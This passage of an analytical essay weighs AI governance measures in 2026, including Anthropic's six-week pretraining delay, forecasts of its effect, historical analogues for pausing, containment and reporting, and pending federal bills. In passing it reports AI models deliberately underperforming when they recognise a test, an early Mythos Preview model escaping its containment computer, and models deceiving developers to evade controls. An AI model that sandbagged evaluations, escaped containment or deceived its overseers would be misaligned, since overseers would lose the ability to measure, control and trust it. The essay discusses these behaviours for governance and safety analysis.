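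The discovery has already changed plans, which most of the older interim measures did not do in their first weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI hurried because of the finding and the warning. Keeping the details secret helped in a different way, by giving everyone else a better chance of finishing the switch before an attack becomes public. How useful that time is depends on how many other organisations bring their own plans forward.

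### Putting off the next model

Five days before the encryption announcement, Anthropic's chief executive described a pause in training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that companies should slow down enough to do it safely. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted to make the model's parameters harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

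Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Separately, it had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters for detecting misuse were not good enough.

Engineers can do some safety work during a pause, before the new model exists. They can improve computer security and do some alignment research on older models, but they can't find out how the new model behaves without training it.

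Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the news on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay would fail the fourth test. Another reader replied that staff would probably expose a fake pause.

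Anthropic's second commitment was to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. AI models increasingly help with AI research, so each one can speed up work on its successor. The company describes the waiting period as an experiment, and Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where it is sensible to stop the car. Häggström supposed for the sake of argument that AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because research would continue with the older models.

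### Why six weeks might mean three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much these measures would slow AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thought was a slight underestimate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate how long the waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything.

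| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

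A version of the model that the group described in *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) works roughly as follows:

1. It starts with the length of programming task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete, and extends the trend to the point where AI could do all of a company's programming.
2. It adjusts the trend for growth in computing power and staff, and for the help that AI gives to AI research.
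3. It estimates when AI will match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments.
4. It then estimates how fast AI could improve itself without human researchers.

The forecasters run this many times with different assumptions and report the middle result.

The training delay has such a small effect mainly because research continues during it. Anthropic's staff can keep finding better methods and use them when training starts in January, but they lose the extra help that the new model would have given them in the meantime.

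A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that help. Suppose the new model would make research g times as fast as it is now. A delay of D days then leaves researchers behind by

D × (g − 1) ÷ g

days. If the new model made research 6% faster, a 42-day delay would set them back by 42 × 0.06 ÷ 1.06, or a little over two days. If it made research 50% faster, they would lose 14 days. The AI Futures Project's model is far more complicated, but an estimate of two to three days makes sense only if one new model adds fairly little to the speed of research. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, including later ones that would speed up research much more.

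There are good reasons not to trust the exact figures. The group acknowledges that only some of its model's values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 adjustable values in the group's model and offers an alternative model with eight, which predicts slower progress. When the AI Futures Project revised its earlier model in 2025, its forecast for fully automated programming moved by three to five years, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence.

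The forecasters can measure a delay in days with a model that can be wrong by years because they compare two versions of the same future, one with the delay and one without, so many of the errors cancel out. Gryphon Scientific used the same approach when it compared altered viruses with natural ones. The answer depends mostly on how much each new AI model speeds up research, and errors about that don't cancel out.

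The December 2025 version also left out AI's effect on designing and making computer chips, which could speed up progress, and it did not separately account for a shortage of training data, which could slow progress down. The group said its translation from skill at AI research to more general abilities was very rough.

More importantly, the estimate is about dangerous capabilities that may be several models away, so we can learn little from it about an unexpected ability in the next model. If the model Anthropic trains in January is as surprising as Mythos Preview was, the delay will have postponed that surprise by about six weeks, at least at Anthropic.

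The value of a delay also depends on how the company uses the time. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft that would have given the model to a hostile government, even if it delays AI progress overall by only three days. The delay could also encourage competitors to delay, which is a large part of Amodei's argument for acting alone. Lifland, who was otherwise critical, thought the 14-day wait would be useful practice.

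The deeper disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that even the 60-day wait would provide only about four months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

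It is too early to say whether the delay bought time in the sense used for the older cases. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as willing to extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic would then be deciding whether it has met a standard it hasn't published. But the company has given outside evaluators, including METR, access similar to its employees'. In January, they could check which protections the company has added since November, and whether it would have held back the training run if those protections had not been ready.

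## Which of the older measures would work on unexpected AI capabilities?

Most of what AI companies and governments tried in 2026 resembles something older. Staged access works like an exposure limit, for example, and a delayed training run is a pause. But an older measure will probably work again only if the circumstances that made it work still exist, and each measure depended on different ones:

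| Measure | What it depended on |
|---|---|
| Pause | Few people could do the work, they all stopped, and the wait was short |
| Containment | The hazard stayed behind barriers, and researchers could study a weaker form of it |
| Exposure limit | People could measure the dose, and harm came slowly enough to correct the limit |
| Registry | The exposure left traces, and there was still time to help later workers |
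| Prior safety argument | Nature had already run something like the experiment |
| Halt-and-notify rule | Researchers noticed the result and recognised what it meant |

### Do these conditions hold for AI?

Harrison Martland could detect radium in a living woman by holding an electroscope above her chest. AI testers have no comparable instrument, so they have to give the model tasks, and a model that fails a task may still have the skill. Models also sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test, and a model that recognises a test could do badly on purpose. Testers can partly overcome these problems by training a copy of the model on the task, which tends to bring out a skill it already has.

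A developer has close control over a model while every copy is on the developer's own computers. It can cut off all users at once, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't recall a copy that somebody has stolen or downloaded.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons focused on physical things that inspectors can track, such as the material for bombs. Encryption, by contrast, is mostly mathematics and software. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition for about two decades and restricted its export, but the determined users who worried officials most could still get it.

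The export rules also did lasting damage. Engineers had built weak "export-grade" encryption into technical standards as an option. In 2023, more than 20 years after the government had dismantled most of the restrictions, researchers linked this practice to security holes in radio systems used by public safety organisations. An interim rule for software can still have effects after it is repealed if other people have built systems around it.

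Training a frontier model takes a data centre full of specialised chips, which a government can find and count. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips, so chip controls are more useful before a training run than after a theft.

Only a few companies can train such models, but they compete, and their leads are short. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and concludes that countries should not give up safety rules for a lead that will soon disappear. That seems right, but when leads are this short, a pause in one country would probably protect people only briefly.

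AI is easier to study safely than most of the older hazards because testers can use imitation networks and aren't physically exposed to what they are testing. Containment can still fail, as it did when an early version of Mythos Preview got out of the computer meant to hold it.

The last condition is that institutions have enough time to respond. Radiation committees were wrong for 20 years and could still protect the next generation of workers, but an attack on a computer network may be over in hours. However, attackers without access to the model have to wait until a similar one becomes available. If the developer finds the ability early and keeps the model secure, this delay may give everyone else about half a year to prepare.

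### How useful are the comparisons?

Nuclear weapons are the most popular comparison for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because we learn something by finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

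This is true, although it tells us only what to avoid. The more useful lessons are about people and governments. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One study in Hatz's review concludes that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's advantage, a conclusion that does not depend on AI resembling nuclear weapons.

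Soviet scientists used recombinant DNA to engineer biological weapons, even though international norms prohibited them. Vermeer treats the technique as having no military use and sets biological weapons aside because of those norms. Recombinant DNA was therefore more like AI in this respect than Vermeer's comparison suggests, and Asilomar offers little reassurance about secret government programmes.

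### Pausing the work

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Office of Congressman Whitesides, the statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. As in 1974, some of the people doing the work wanted limits on it. A pause would cover most of the relevant work if the few companies able to train frontier models all agreed to it.

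This is more agreement than there was when Vermeer wrote that a moratorium on AI research was unlikely to succeed without consensus about the risks. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and even many of the signatories had ignored it. The 2026 statement weakens Vermeer's argument but does not refute it, because its signatories asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, whereas Berg and his colleagues gave up experiments they could have done the next day.

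Vermeer attributes the success of the 1974 pause to a small community and a narrow set of technical questions. Gene editing had neither advantage. Scientists called for a halt to creating babies from edited embryos, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first such births. The work broke Chinese rules, and other researchers had known about it but did not stop it. AI looks more like gene editing, because a lot of money is at stake and people disagree about much more than laboratory safety.

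Some critics of Asilomar would not want AI companies to repeat it even if they could. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) examine a 2017 conference at the same site, where the Future of Life Institute produced 23 principles for AI. They argue that such conferences let the people who develop a technology, and often profit from it, decide what the public debate will be about. When some of the original organisers met again at Asilomar in 2000, the participants agreed that the 1975 model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because of commercial conflicts of interest.

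Blue and Hogan are right about who should write lasting rules. Their objection is weaker against a short emergency pause, because a company that finds a dangerous ability can't hold a public consultation within a day. The company could pause first and let a public authority decide when to restart.

A pause is also useful only if people can answer important questions during it. After a surprise in training, the main questions are whether the ability is real, how much further it goes with better tools, and whether safeguards can block its misuse. Testers can answer all of these with a saved copy of the model, without continuing the training run. By the reasoning in the opening section, a pause of a few weeks could easily be worthwhile, because the chance of learning something useful is high. Testing the saved copy can't show what the next model will do, so a long pause would need its own research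 programme.

Some people hope that a leading company could build up an advantage and then use it for a long pause to do safety work. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, citing Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, objects that the key ideas would leak even under security as tight as at Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for research. Ord concludes that safety work should not wait until just before powerful AI arrives. So a pause is a poor substitute for earlier research, though it may still help with a particular surprise.

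### Containing the model

AI developers already use a form of containment. In their safety frameworks, they list dangerous abilities to test for and promise stronger protections for models that have them. Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, defined AI Safety Levels loosely based on the levels biologists use for dangerous organisms. In May 2025 the company applied its third level to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed it. This follows the NIH's 1976 approach of starting strict and relaxing the rules as evidence came in.

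Containment lets people keep studying what they have found, and software barriers are quick to change. A developer can block a model's internet access in minutes, whereas a biologist who needed a P4 laboratory in 1977 usually couldn't find one to use. The developer can also give different groups of staff different levels of access and record everything the model does.

A security level based on measured ability can be too low for a model with a capability that nobody measured in time. The model may have been running for weeks under protection designed for a weaker one, and improving security afterwards doesn't help if a thief has already copied the parameters. A developer should protect each new model as though it were one level more dangerous than its predecessor, and lower the level only after testing. This costs money and slows down staff, but it doesn't require anyone to predict the capability.

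AI also has no established equivalent of Brenner's crippled bacteria, which could not live outside the laboratory. A stolen model works just as well on the thief's computers. Hatz mentions proposals to adapt permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, for AI. Such a lock would be valuable, but a thief with the complete file would have unlimited time to remove it.

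Many protections also begin only when a company releases a model. In a letter to the Senate that September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for examinations before companies use their models internally, as well as before public release. They complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. A company's own researchers are usually the first to use a model, so containment that starts at release misses the period when its developers know least about it.

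### Limiting who can use it

Staged access limits exposure by limiting the number of users. Suppose one user in 100,000 would seriously misuse a model. Among a million users, there would be about ten cases of serious misuse. With 1,000 users chosen at random, there would be about a 1% chance of even one case, and vetting should reduce that chance further.

A developer can also measure exposure much better than Mutscheller could, because it knows who used the model and what they asked. It can tighten the limit the same day. The US government now relies on limits on exposure too. An order that President Trump signed on 2 June asked companies for access to their most powerful models 30 days before release. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) stresses that giving access was voluntary. California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking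 voluntary review of top AI models* adds that the companies and the government would choose "trusted partners" to get the models early.

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how quickly a voluntary request can become more binding. OpenAI had planned an open launch before the government asked for staged access. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given a broad launch "the green light". The Center for American Progress sees this as formalising government approval for the release of frontier models.

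But the calculation assumes that harm comes from customers. Staged access doesn't prevent theft of the model or protect anyone if the model behaves dangerously while the company's own staff are using it. The calculation also assumes that one misuse does limited damage. A radiologist who exceeded the limit mostly injured himself, but one person with a powerful enough model could injure thousands of others.

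### Keeping a record

A registry of AI incidents and capabilities would be cheap and would produce results much sooner than the radium follow-up did. Some reporting is already required, but mostly for accidents.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model reaches a set amount of training computation.

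An unexpected capability may not count as a reportable incident under California, New York or European law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft, indicates that California's law and New York's similar RAISE Act generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. The European definition of a serious incident is also based on harm. A company that finds a dangerous capability during training, before anyone has misused it, could therefore comply with these incident-reporting rules without reporting it immediately.

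California's law partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers normally send these every three months, so half the diffusion lag could pass before officials receive one. How well the law works also depends partly on how officials implement it, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere.

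Defining what to report is difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

It would be simpler to have developers register a forecast before each training run and the test results afterwards, because nobody would need to decide whether a result was an "incident". If three of the first 20 runs produced a dangerous skill well above its forecast, the estimated rate of surprises would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%. That is imprecise, but no such figure exists at present. Companies would have some incentive to forecast high so that nothing counted as a surprise. A regulator could discourage this by requiring protections that match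 the forecast.

### Arguing that the model is safe

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest one for an AI model is that it lacks the dangerous capability. Physicists could argue that colliders were safe because cosmic rays had produced similar collisions for billions of years without catastrophe. Frontier models have no comparable natural record, so an argument of this kind has to rely on tests.

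Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous skill, and that the tests would detect the skill 80% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the model has the skill anyway is

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.05

or about one in 20. A second test that is equally good and fully independent would reduce this to about 1%. But if the model failed the first test because it recognised that it was being tested, it may well do the same in the second, and the extra test adds little. Ord and colleagues' point about flawed arguments therefore matters far more here than it did for colliders, because the chance of error is easily large enough to worry about.

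The developer can make a stronger case by adding separate reasons, for example that security would prevent theft and that monitoring would catch misuse even if the tests were wrong. Writing the argument down also lets outsiders criticize it. Kent found mistakes in the collider papers because the papers laid out their reasoning.

The collider reports came before the first collision, but a developer can't test a model before training it. A safety case written before training therefore has to assume that the model might turn out to be dangerous and show that the company could contain it. That is harder than arguing that a finished model is harmless, but only a safety case written before training deals with a surprise during training.

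### Stopping when something unexpected happens

Of the older measures, a halt-and-notify rule applies most directly to a capability that appears unexpectedly during training. The rule is easier to follow in AI than in virology, because a developer can stop a training run, save the latest copy of the model, and later resume from that copy or an earlier one, while a virologist can't return an altered virus to an earlier state.

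The U.S. government's July 2026 policy on pathogens, with its 24-hour rule, generally wouldn't apply to unexpected AI capabilities. Its prohibition excludes purely computational research, even when researchers use software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The policy therefore doesn't require a company to stop work if its model unexpectedly learns to design a dangerous virus, though a biologist who unexpectedly makes one must stop at once. A White House group will monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

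The rule needs a trigger. The dispute over the Wuhan experiments showed that people can argue even about a numerical one, but a vague one would be worse, because a company under pressure to finish will find reasons to continue. The trigger also has to allow for chance. Suppose a developer tests 40 dangerous skills at ten points during training, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. That makes 400 tests and an average of four false alarms in every run. Staff would soon stop taking them seriously. If the rule required a halt only when an independent repeat of the test gave the same result, the average would fall to

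400 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.04

or one unnecessary halt in 25 runs. The repeat might take a day, which is a small price for a rule that people will actually follow.

The strongest objection to the rule, as with pathogens, is that it gives people a reason not to look for unexpected capabilities. The rule therefore needs a fixed list of compulsory tests and a schedule for running them, preferably with some of the tests run by outsiders.

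### A worked case

Imagine that a company tests its unfinished model every two weeks. One saved copy can exploit 3% of the software flaws in a test, and the next can exploit 30%. The company had forecast 5%. If all six measures were in place, they would require roughly this:

| Measure | First day | First month | First half year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt-and-notify | Repeat the test, stop the run and tell the regulator | Establish how far the skill goes | Restart on agreed conditions, or abandon the run |
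| Containment | Cut off the internet and most staff access | Raise security to match the skill | Relax it only if new evidence supports this |
| Registry | Record the forecast and the result | Warn other developers to check their models | Compare the case with other surprises |
| Pause | Hold similar runs at the same company | Ask competitors to hold theirs, with a list of questions to answer | End the pause, or renew it for stated reasons |
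| Safety case | Too early to write one | Argue for use by a few defenders, and pay critics to respond | Revise the argument for wider use |
| Staged access | No outside users | Admit the first defenders | Widen access as people repair their software |

The company could easily do these things too slowly. On average, a week passes between the jump in skill and the next test. Checking for mistakes in the test might take two weeks. The company might then use the whole 15 days that California allows for reporting an incident, assuming that this counts as one, and the government might test the model for 30 days, the period in the June order. That adds up to

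7 + 14 + 15 + 30 = 66 days

which is more than a third of a six-month diffusion lag. If the company told the government about its suspicions on the first day and both tested the model together, the same work would take 37 days.

The 29 days saved may matter less than they seem to. In spring 2026, open-source projects repaired fewer than two serious flaws a day, and at that pace 29 more days would allow about 50 more repairs. Paying more people to write and check repairs would help more than speeding up the paperwork, and a government could start before any surprise occurred.

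The request to competitors is the most doubtful entry in the table. Competitors would have to believe the danger was real, but the company could not show them much evidence without revealing how its model worked. They might also suspect a trick to slow them down. Hatz describes a similar difficulty in nuclear safety, where countries needed a lot of trust to help each other with complex technologies because helping risked exposing sensitive information. A government tester that had seen the evidence could vouch for it without passing on the details.

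### The bills and the accord

By early December 2026 there were three serious federal bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Main measures | How a restriction would end |
|---|---|---|
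| MONITOR Act | Approval before release, with checks by independent organisations | Approval ends the wait for that model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards, incident reports, limits on growth in capabilities, emergency halts | No exit rule in the sponsors' announcement |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Public registry of developers, incident reports, audits, emergency orders | Orders expire, and must state the conditions for lifting them |
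| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Commitments are voluntary |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require a form of prior safety argument. But approval before release comes too late if an unexpected capability appears during training, because the model already exists by then and the company's staff may be using it.

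The SAFE AI Act covers more of the problem. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes incident reporting, penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues add that government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, could also make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit could trigger a halt, because a sudden jump in any skill would exceed it.

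Most of the SAFE AI Act, however, would not take effect for 18 months. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every eight months, as AISI first estimated, it would grow about fivefold in that time. At AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months, it would grow about 14-fold. The emergency power would start almost immediately, so for more than a year the government could stop a model but would lack most of the inspections that would help it decide when to do so.

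The original FRONTIER Act has the clearest exit rule. Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains how its emergency orders would work:

1. An independent organisation that the developer has hired finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and tells the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can order a provisional halt to the model's development, release or internal use. The order expires after 45 days.
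3. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
4. Every order states the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed.

The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. This would have improved on most of the older measures. The 1936 tolerance dose and the gain-of-function suspensions could continue without anyone reviewing the evidence, but an order under this bill would lapse unless somebody reviewed the evidence again. The sponsors have since changed at least one part of the bill. The July version would have overridden some state laws, whereas Hashim and colleagues say that none of the current bills would override stronger ones.

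The bill is less suitable for an unexpected capability found during training than for a model already causing alarm. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable, material risk of contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. To justify an emergency order, that risk must also be present or impending. A newly discovered capability in a model that nobody outside the company can use might not qualify. Large developers would still have to report catastrophic risks from internal use, so the government might learn about the capability without being able to stop the training run.

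An expiry date can also end a restriction just because the regulator hasn't finished its work. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a proposed framework in which companies could release a model if CAISI failed to finish its evaluation before a deadline. A short-staffed agency would then approve models by missing deadlines. FRONTIER's 45-day limit carries the same risk, since an order could lapse before the tests were finished. A better rule would combine the deadline with guaranteed staff and computing power for the testers.

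An emergency power is easier to propose without these details. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July on a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies. Like the June order, such a shutdown would also take the model away from defenders.

The White House accord of 29 September is the only one of these arrangements already in operation. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may be hired before there are standards to check against. Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible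 Innovation warned that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

Even so, the auditors could be useful if a model does something its developer did not expect this winter. They could check whether the company ran its tests on schedule and what it did with the results, and they could start before Congress votes on anything. But they could not order a company to stop, and the White House's deadlines do not include a duty to tell the government when a training run goes wrong.
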